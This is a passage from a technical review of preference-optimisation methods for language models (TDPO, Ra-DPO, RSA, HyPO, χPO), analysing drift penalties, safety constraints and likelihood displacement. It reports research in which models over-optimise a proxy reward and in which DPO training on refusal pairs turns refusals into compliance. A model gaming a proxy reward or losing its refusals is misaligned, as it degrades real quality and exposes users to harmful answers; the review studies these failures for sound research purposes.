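Less drift at the same alpha could simply mean a heavier penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, which is about the drift at an average position in the dialogue experiments. With the cost $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ and the sign convention for costs, the measures give the following values.

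| Measure of drift | Value |
|---|---|
| Average (forward KL) | 0.0050 |
| Average of the worst 99% | 0.0060 |
| Average of the worst 95% | 0.0103 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=5$ | 0.029 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=9$ | 0.045 |
| Average of the worst 5% or 1% | 0.105 |

The forward KL is small because the negative cost of the more likely token nearly cancels the positive cost of the other. A tail measure ignores the negative cost. With the same alpha and beta, the entropic measure at 5 is about six times the forward KL, and the average of the worst 1 per cent is 21 times the forward KL. The tail average exceeds the KL by the largest factor when the departure is small. If the policy moves further, to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL roughly quadruples while the tail cost only doubles.

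This could also explain why Ra-DPO2's advantage was clearest at small alpha. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the risk ratio accumulates risk step by step, so it still responds to large departures even when its weight is low. A simpler explanation may be that TDPO2 has hardly any penalty at small alpha, so a heavier one makes more difference.

A fair test would raise TDPO2's alpha until its drift matched Ra-DPO2's, then compare their accuracy. Zeng and colleagues plotted reward against divergence in their film experiment, which lets readers compare methods this way. Zhang and colleagues instead plotted drift and accuracy separately, against training steps and against alpha. Their runs already provide part of the answer, since raising alpha from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the top of the drift scale for the 1.4B model from 1.0 to 0.6. Plotting accuracy against drift for all the runs would show whether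 Ra-DPO2 beats TDPO2 with a larger alpha.

The meaning of $\mu$ also matters. Under the CVaR formula in the appendix, $\mu = 0.99$ selects the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. If the code instead uses $\mu$ as the share of outcomes to average, 0.99 gives almost the ordinary mean, and Ra-DPO is TDPO with a slightly heavier penalty. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, which should show which definition they used.

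### Win rates with an unclear judge

For the last test, Zhang and colleagues used the models trained on the Anthropic data to answer AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Its margins of error are 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the plain win rate.

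| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| PPO (offline variant) | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

The paper is unclear about which model judged these comparisons. The table's caption describes a comparison with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which the text calls the default baseline, but the text also says that the win rates are "evaluated based on" a chat model built on Pythia 12B. The most natural reading is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the competing answers and the Pythia model judged, but GPT-4 Turbo may instead have judged the models against the Pythia model.

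On the natural reading of the table, Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters beat GPT-4 Turbo more than half the time. This is hard to believe, because Llama 3 8B Instruct won only 41 to 45 per cent of the AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo described earlier, after DPO training. It is more likely that the judge was weak and often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, which would put every method near 50 per cent. If the roles of judge and baseline were reversed, the models would be about as good as a 12B Pythia model, which is plausible. In either case, the table is not evidence that these models write as well as GPT-4.

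The AlpacaEval results can at most support a ranking of the training methods. The plain win rates span 2.4 points with margins of error of nearly 2 points each, so they don't separate the methods. The length-controlled rates do seem to separate them, since Ra-DPO2 leads TDPO2 by 3.5 points, about five times the combined error if the margins are standard errors. But the two methods' plain win rates are practically equal, so the whole lead comes from the length correction. Ra-DPO2 probably achieved the same win rate with shorter answers, which may be useful but has no obvious connection to risk. AlpacaEval's usual standard errors also cover only the choice of requests, not variation between training runs.

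### What these tests leave out

Zhang and colleagues argue for Ra-DPO because an average can hide a bad tail, but all their results are averages or shares. They do not report the finished models' sequential risk ratios, the worst responses, or how often a token lost most of its probability. Two models with the same sequential KL may differ in all of these. Showing that Ra-DPO reduces the extreme losses at equal KL would be direct evidence for the risk measure. The next-token distributions needed to test this are already available during training.

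They are concerned that a model loses its ability to reason and make decisions when it drifts from the reference model. Testing mathematics or factual knowledge before and after training would check for this directly. Nguyen and colleagues used six tests of general ability for TBPO, but the Ra-DPO experiments include none. A low KL on dialogue responses is only indirect evidence that a model can still do mathematics.

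Ji and Wan do plot the risk score of each token in a school mathematics problem. They find scattered high scores after ordinary DPO but lower, more even ones after TLRS-DPO. However, their comparison across five benchmarks again uses averages, and the risk score measures drift.

### When the reference model is harmful

Limiting drift keeps the model close to the reference model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful content for this reason, and recommend adding risk measures to methods that also model how harmful a response is. They later did this in risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA). *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests RSA on Alpaca-7B-reproduced, which, before RSA training, gave a list of steps when asked how to smuggle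 illegal goods across a border.

Suppose a reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and the first token determines which. The harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal.

| | Reference model | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Average harm | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| CVaR of harm, worst 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
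| Forward KL from the reference model | 0 | 3.82 |
| CVaR of drift, worst 10% | 0 | 4.50 |

The safer policy scores better on both measures of harm but worse on both measures of drift. Replacing the average with CVaR increases the drift penalty further, because the tail consists of the token that the reference model used most often and the policy now almost never uses. In this example, that token begins the harmful answer, so penalising the tail discourages the change that safety training is supposed to make.

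If the reference model is harmless, a drift limit can prevent some harm indirectly. But drift is only loosely related to harm, since a model can change its style a great deal without becoming dangerous, and a small increase in the probability of one dangerous answer hardly changes the average drift.

Risk measures can also act on the quality of the outputs, as in the static method of Chaudhary and colleagues. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, it maximises

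$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

where $G$ is the reward of a whole response and $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes, not TDPO's coefficient. A bad answer lowers this objective whether or not the reference model would have written it.

### How RSA adds a safety limit

RSA builds on two earlier methods that treat helpfulness and safety as separate goals. Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model, then uses PPO to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, which replaces this procedure with successive DPO-like steps. SACPO relies on the result that one can obtain the best policy under a safety limit directly from a policy already trained for reward.

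RSA works token by token. With superscripts $r$ for reward and $c$ for cost, it looks for the next-token distribution that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A^r(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^c+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A^c(s,z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le d$$

Here $J^c$ is the expected cost before the update and $d$ is the limit. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of cost in units of reward, and the solution is

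$$\pi^*(z\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^r(s,z)-\lambda Q^c(s,z)}{(1+\lambda)\beta}\Big)$$

The exponential of a difference is a product, so the solution splits into two factors that training can apply in succession:

1. Train the starting model on labels for helpfulness, which multiplies its probabilities by $e^{Q^r/((1+\lambda)\beta)}$ and rescales them to give a helpful policy $\pi_r$.
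2. Freeze $\pi_r$ as the new reference model and train on labels for harmlessness, which multiplies its probabilities by $e^{-Q^c/\beta'}$ with $\beta'=(1+\lambda)\beta/\lambda$.

Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward and cost of 0. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the helpfulness step raises the first response's probability to 0.66. The safety step then lowers it to 0.34, which is also the result of solving the whole problem at once.

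The theorem printed by Zhang and colleagues differs from this in two places. It omits the minus sign before $Q^c$, and without that sign the safety step would raise the risky response from 0.66 to 0.88. Their definition of $\pi_r$ also uses $\beta$ where the combined solution requires $(1+\lambda)\beta$. If only the sign were corrected, the risky response would stay at 0.66. The missing sign probably doesn't affect training, because their preference formula makes the response with the higher $c$ more likely to win. In that formula $c$ behaves like a safety score, so training on pairs in which the safer response wins moves the model toward safer responses.

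Including the KL term in the safety limit can rule out a safe policy for being too different from a harmful reference model. With the harmful reference model from the last example, $\beta=0.1$ and a limit of 0.2, a policy that always refuses causes no harm, but it breaks the limit because its drift term is $0.1\times\log(1/0.1)=0.23$. Zhang and colleagues add the term to obtain an upper bound on the cost, so they intend some caution, but in this example no policy satisfies the limit.

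### Where risk enters the RSA loss

For the safety step, RSA uses the Ra-DPO2 loss with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, and either CVaR or the entropic measure. The term that contains the risk measure is

$$D_{\text{SRR}}(x,y;\pi_r\,|\,\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_r}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_r(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\Big)$$

This is again a risk of drift, now measured from a model trained only for helpfulness. Harm enters the loss only through labels that record which response is safer, not how harmful each one is. A dangerous answer and a mildly rude one are therefore labelled the same way if each is the less safe response in its pair. The loss has no mechanism for giving rare, severe harm extra weight, although Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA explicitly suppresses it. Their theory also includes a risk measure in the recursion for future cost, but the recursion has the same form as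 in Ra-DPO, where the measure acts on a next state that is already certain.

The training also does not enforce the limit $d$. Zhang and colleagues avoid adjusting $\lambda$ during training because estimates of a language model's safety are noisy, so they vary the strength of the safety step and compare the results. A variant called RSA(P), modelled on one in SACPO, uses a deliberately large $\lambda$ and then averages the resulting model's weights with those of $\pi_r$ in a proportion $q$ to $1-q$. Varying $q$ produces a range of compromises from one pair of models without further training, but developers have to measure the harm of each compromise themselves.

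### RSA against Safe RLHF and SACPO

Zhang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from Alpaca-7B-reproduced and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They trained SACPO themselves with nearly the same settings as RSA, but used three publicly released models for Safe RLHF, so differences in data and training may explain part of any gap between those models and RSA.

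DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored the answers to 129 ordinary requests and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues report that RSA and SACPO both beat Safe RLHF overall, and that RSA achieved the best combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. They show the win rates only in charts.

They also plot the spread of harmlessness scores for each type of harmful prompt, and find it narrower for RSA. This comes closer to measuring a tail than anything in the Ra-DPO experiments, but 83 prompts are too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a model gave a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, a test with one answer per prompt would find no harmful answers 43 per cent of the time. Outside language models, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem in reinforcement learning, where CVaR estimates became unstable when violations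 were rare.

All four printed sample answers from SACPO's weight-averaged variant end in loops, and one repeats an unrelated exercise on rewriting a sentence in the active voice. RSA's printed answers don't loop. The loops could come from the way Zhang and colleagues retrained SACPO, so they are weak evidence about the original method.

The only exact figures come from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of multi-turn interactions are unsafe. The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Recall is the share of unsafe records the model flags, specificity is the share of safe records it passes, and F1 combines recall with the share of its warnings that are correct. The percentages are consistent with a test on 200 unsafe and 214 safe records. The last row and the average in the last column can be calculated from these counts.

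| Method | F1 (%) | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Average of recall and specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.0 | 64.0 | 39.7 | 51.9 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0 | 71.5 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3 | 72.5 | 36.4 | 54.5 |
| SACPO | 62.5 | 83.0 | 22.9 | 53.0 |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7 | 91.0 | 30.8 | 60.9 |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8 | 81.0 | 49.1 | 65.0 |
| Calling every record unsafe | 65.1 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

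F1 is a poor guide here because labelling every record unsafe scores higher than every method except RSA. The last column is more informative, and shows that SACPO mostly learned to flag more records as unsafe, while RSA with CVaR became better at distinguishing unsafe records from safe ones. RSA with CVaR still flagged about half of the safe records.

This is the best evidence for RSA, but it concerns whether a model recognises harm in other conversations. A model may recognise a dangerous action and still carry it out when asked. The comparison with SACPO also can't isolate the effect of the risk measure, because RSA adds token-level divergence terms too. Running RSA with an ordinary average in place of $\Phi$ would separate the two effects.

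### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

A limit on average cost lets a model compensate for a severe failure by being very safe on other prompts. If the cost is −1 on 99 prompts and 50 on one, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with one based on first-order stochastic dominance. For every threshold, the probability that the model's cost exceeds it must be no higher than under a comparison distribution. Many mild successes can't offset one catastrophe under this rule, because the probability of exceeding a high threshold is limited separately. Their method, RAD, applies its risk control to harm itself, which the RSA loss does not. Its protection depends on the comparison distribution, because one with a substantial chance of severe harm would allow the model the same chance.

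## Likelihood against drift from the reference model

Most of the methods so far try to fit people's preferences without moving far from the reference model. How well they succeed depends on the measure, because papers report at least four different quantities under names like "alignment" and "drift", and training can improve one while making another worse.

| Quantity | Formula | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
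| Likelihood of the preferred response | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | Preferred responses in the data |
| Margin between the two responses | $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ | Pairs in the data |
| Drift on the dataset's texts | $D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y;\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$ | Responses in the data, over the whole vocabulary at each position |
| Drift on the model's own texts | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))$ | Responses sampled from the trained model |

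The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. TDPO adds a term for drift from the reference model, measured on the dataset's texts. RLHF penalises drift on the model's own texts. One can estimate this drift by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging their log-ratios against the reference model.

### When both log-probabilities fall

Suppose the two responses in a pair have log-probabilities of −100 and −105, and both fall by 50. The gap between them is still 5 and the reference model has not changed, so the DPO loss stays the same. The implicit reward still ranks the pair the same way, so accuracy doesn't change either.

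A whole response loses very little probability, because its starting value of $e^{-100}$ was already practically zero. The change is easier to see at single positions. Over 200 tokens, a fall of 50 in log-probability is an average of 0.25 per token, which multiplies a token's probability by 0.78. A token that had a probability of 0.80 now has 0.62, and the other 0.18 must go to other tokens at that position.

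DPO's loss does not depend on where the lost probability goes, but a divergence over the whole vocabulary does. If the 0.18 is spread over all the other tokens in proportion to their old probabilities, the forward KL at that position is 0.07. If it all goes to one token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.01, the forward KL is 0.17. The reverse KL differs more between the two cases, at 0.08 and 0.39.

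### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model answers with a single token to show whether it agrees. They ran supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

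| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

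The largest fall in likelihood, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. A fall in likelihood is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also checks which outputs gained probability.

It is odd that this happens with one prompt and one token per response. If training could set each token's logit separately, DPO would only raise "No" and lower "Never", and "No" could not lose probability. But a network computes its logits from shared parameters. Each token has a fixed-length vector, its unembedding $W_z$, and the logit is the inner product of that vector with a hidden embedding of the context. Razin and colleagues analyse training with a small learning rate, treating the hidden embeddings as free parameters. For single-token responses, they show that the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to

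$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning. When the two responses mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction can point towards something quite different.

A toy model with one adjustable dimension shows how preference training can make the preferred response less likely. "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and other features fix their starting probabilities at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Because "Never" is further along the scale than "No", the model can favour "No" over "Never" only by moving the hidden value towards the "Yes" end. A move of 3 raises the log-odds of "No" over "Never" by 3, as the label requires, but it also raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.05 to 0.96 and cuts that of "No" from 0.85 to 0.04.

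### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one.

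After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, the paper proposes the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred and rejected responses,

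$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Subsets with higher scores led to larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, in exactly the predicted order, while subsets with low scores led to increases. Edit distance, which had earlier been proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls.

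Keeping only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The filter discards a lot of data, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers kept more than 15 per cent of the pairs. The result is still good evidence that pairs with no clear difference are a large part of the problem.

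### What TDPO would do in the toy model

When both responses are single tokens, their only context is the same prompt. TDPO1's two divergences therefore cancel, as they do in a shared opening, so TDPO1 is identical to DPO in this case. Ra-DPO1 is also identical to DPO, whatever the risk measure.

TDPO2 still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The following table shows where the "Yes", "No" and "Never" example would end up if training continued indefinitely.

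| $\alpha$ | Final probability of "No" | Final probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |
| 0.5 | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

At the default of 0.5, the pull slows the movement towards "Yes" but never balances the push from the label. Larger values stop the movement, but in the film-review experiment they also made the reward hard to improve. The example is harsher than real training because a real network has many dimensions in which to separate two words. I expect TDPO2 to reduce displacement somewhat in practice, but I am basing that on a toy model.

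### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Displacement concerns the texts in the data, while other work examines whether the trained model's own answers get better or worse as it drifts from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this for methods with an explicit reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. Such over-optimisation, seen earlier in beam search, can lower the true reward.

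DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of beta and saved checkpoints during the single epoch of training. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

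Win rates first rose with KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. With a loose constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after about a quarter of the data and got worse from there, while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results:

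$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support the existence of a hump more strongly than its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. These results weaken any argument based on accuracy alone, including those based on Ra-DPO's accuracy curves and, if the "accuracy" reported for TDPO2 was also that of the implicit reward, on its lead on the dialogue data.

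These models are small and old, and the larger ones were already less affected, so the peak is unlikely to fall at the same point in current systems. The pattern appeared again in 2025, when DPO's win rate fell as Zhu and colleagues trained the model to convergence.

### Why some fall in likelihood is unavoidable

If the reference model imitates the preferred responses well, those responses are roughly samples from it. Their average log-ratio is then roughly minus the forward KL, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this average log-ratio and found that, as the preferred responses became less likely, win rates again rose at first and later fell. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

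Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that this premise is less realistic than assuming the reference model generated both responses in each pair. Under their assumption, the arithmetic applies to the average of the two log-ratios, which must still decrease on fresh data. But the preferred response can become more likely if the rejected one's log-ratio falls by more than the preferred one's rises.

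### Responses that the data do not cover

A model can minimise the DPO loss while giving nearly all its probability to a response that is not in the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, only two of which are in the data. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever these two responses have equal log-ratios. With a uniform reference model, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this condition, and so do probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, 0 and 1.

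Song and colleagues show that the problem can occur even with consistent labels and accurately learned rewards. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A third has a reference probability of $10^{-40}$, so it never appears in the data. DPO learns rewards for the first two that are each only 0.01 too low. With a beta of 0.1, each keeps $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5 per cent, of its probability, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to the third response. The reverse KL is then about 8.5, and it would be infinite if the third response's reference probability were exactly zero.

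Their general result uses the idea of coverage. A reference model covers a policy if the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a moderate upper limit. DPO needs the reference model to cover every policy that training could produce. RLHF needs it to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence, because the reverse KL penalty already rules out the others. If the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best RLHF policy satisfies

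$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

since the reference model itself incurs no penalty, and a better policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over it. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 20, which is loose but finite.

The practical remedy in the same paper, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a reverse KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. The samples need no labels, though generating them makes training slower. On Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per setting, it gave these results:

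| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reverse KL on own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 69 works out to at least 1.3 per token. In the Ra-DPO dialogue experiments, sequential KL was around 0.005 per token. The two figures come from different texts and tasks, but the gap is wide enough that conclusions about drift from one setting may not hold in the other.

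HyPO also helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its MT-Bench score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so the penalty mostly prevented a loss.

### How far the per-token terms help

TDPO's divergence covers every possible next token, so it does register when probability moves away from the text of a data set response. If the three responses in the last example are treated as single tokens, the forward KL is 0.10 and the reverse KL is 8.5. Forward KL weights each token by its reference probability, so it includes the 9.5 per cent that the two familiar tokens lost but almost nothing for the implausible token that gained it.

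A risk measure doesn't change this. Both familiar tokens score 0.10, so there is no tail to emphasise, and CVaR and the entropic measure also give 0.10.

No per-token term applies once the model's output departs from the text in the data set. A policy that gives each token of a response a probability of 0.8 reproduces the first 20 tokens only about 1 per cent of the time. Everything it writes after departing from both responses depends on how the network generalises. Nguyen and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that small errors in early tokens can cascade through later ones, and they want a policy that is optimal after every prefix. But TBPO's loss, like those of TDPO and Ra-DPO, includes only prefixes from the two responses in each pair, and cascading errors are least likely to lead to those prefixes.

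### A stronger penalty on large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty even when measured on the right texts. If a policy always gives a response that the reference model writes once in a hundred samples, its reverse KL is 4.6. If the reference model writes that response once in a million samples, the KL is 13.8, only three times as much, although it takes ten thousand times as many samples to see the response once. The chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the policy, grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples needed.

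Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), penalises both divergences. In the loss, the only change besides clipping extreme margins is to replace the logarithm of the probability ratio $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal DPO policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. The limit under χPO is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

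χPO also reacts to a shared fall in likelihood, but only up to a point. With log-ratios of +2 and −5 and a beta of 0.1, its margin is 1.44. If both log-ratios fall by 50, the margin drops to 0.70 and the loss nearly doubles, whereas DPO's stays the same. Once both responses are far less likely than under the reference model, $z$ is practically zero and a further shared fall costs nothing.

The main theorem guarantees that, with a suitable beta, χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. But the theorem assumes a limit on the gap in implicit reward between any two responses, including ones outside the data, and the theorem's bound gets worse as that limit rises. In the example with the $10^{-40}$ response, the gap would be around $10^{38}$, so the bound would be useless. Like DPO's loss, the χPO loss evaluates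 only responses in the data, so something else has to keep the model from such extremes.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not give this guarantee in general. Such a term did prevent the loss of refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. The findings are compatible because a method can fail in the worst case and still work on a particular data set.

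### What beta, alpha and mu control

A higher beta usually means less drift, and Rafailov and colleagues found a clear relation between the two. But beta only scales the margin, so the DPO loss doesn't respond to a fall in both log-probabilities, whatever the value of beta.

Raising alpha in TDPO2 strengthens the pull towards the reference model, but only along rejected responses.

In Ra-DPO, Zhang and colleagues use $\mu$ to set how much the worst outcomes count at each position. Changing $\mu$ also changes the size of the penalty, even when $\alpha$ is fixed. None of the three parameters changes which texts the loss is computed on.

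### A fair comparison

Every method here has a setting that balances fitting the preferences against staying close to the reference model, so comparing two methods at one setting each reveals little. For their film-review plot of reward against divergence, Zeng and colleagues ran TDPO2 with several values of alpha but DPO only with a beta of 0.1. DPO's curve therefore comes from successive checkpoints of one configuration, and DPO with a different beta might have matched TDPO2. Similarly, HyPO had a higher win rate and lower KL than DPO, but a better-tuned beta for DPO might have narrowed the gap.

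The study by Rafailov and colleagues is a better template, with seven betas, three model sizes and checkpoints throughout training. A comparison of DPO, TDPO2 and Ra-DPO2 could use the same design, with as many tuning runs for the baseline as for the new method. For each run, one would plot a judge's verdict on newly written answers against the reverse KL on those answers, then compare the best results at equal drift. Using sequential KL on the data set instead would favour TDPO2. Longer answers tend to accumulate more KL, so it helps to report drift per token as well.

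### When drift is learning

Of two models that have drifted equally far from the reference model, one may have learned something useful and the other something harmful. Song and colleagues give an example of how similar the two can look. Three responses, which one might call rude, curt and polite, lie on a line in the model's representation. Each starts with a probability of one third, and the data contain only comparisons in which curt beats rude. To raise the log-odds of curt over rude by 2, the model moves along the line, and the probabilities become 0.02 for rude, 0.12 for curt and 0.87 for polite.

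The preferred response has lost almost two thirds of its probability to a response that no labeller saw. This is likelihood displacement by definition, but it is also what a developer would want. Probability shifts in the same way as in the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", and the only difference is whether quality keeps improving in the direction that training moves the model. Neither the loss nor any KL divergence can determine this, because it depends on the quality of the third response.

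Someone has to check which outputs gained probability. For short answers, one can list the tokens whose probability rose most, as Razin and colleagues did. For longer ones, the practical test is to sample from checkpoints throughout training, have people or a strong judge model compare the samples, and check abilities that the preference data do not cover. Large drift may be the aim if the reference model is harmful, but even a small drift is too much if it turns refusals into compliance.

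### Use in open recipes

Open post-training recipes still used DPO-type losses in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) uses a variant called anchored preference optimisation. Its loss depends on each response's own log-ratio as well as the gap between the two, so it would change if both log-ratios fell by 50.

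Both recipes pair answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one for at least part of their preference data. This makes the two answers clearly different, as Razin and colleagues recommend. Neither adds a per-token divergence or a risk measure to the loss.
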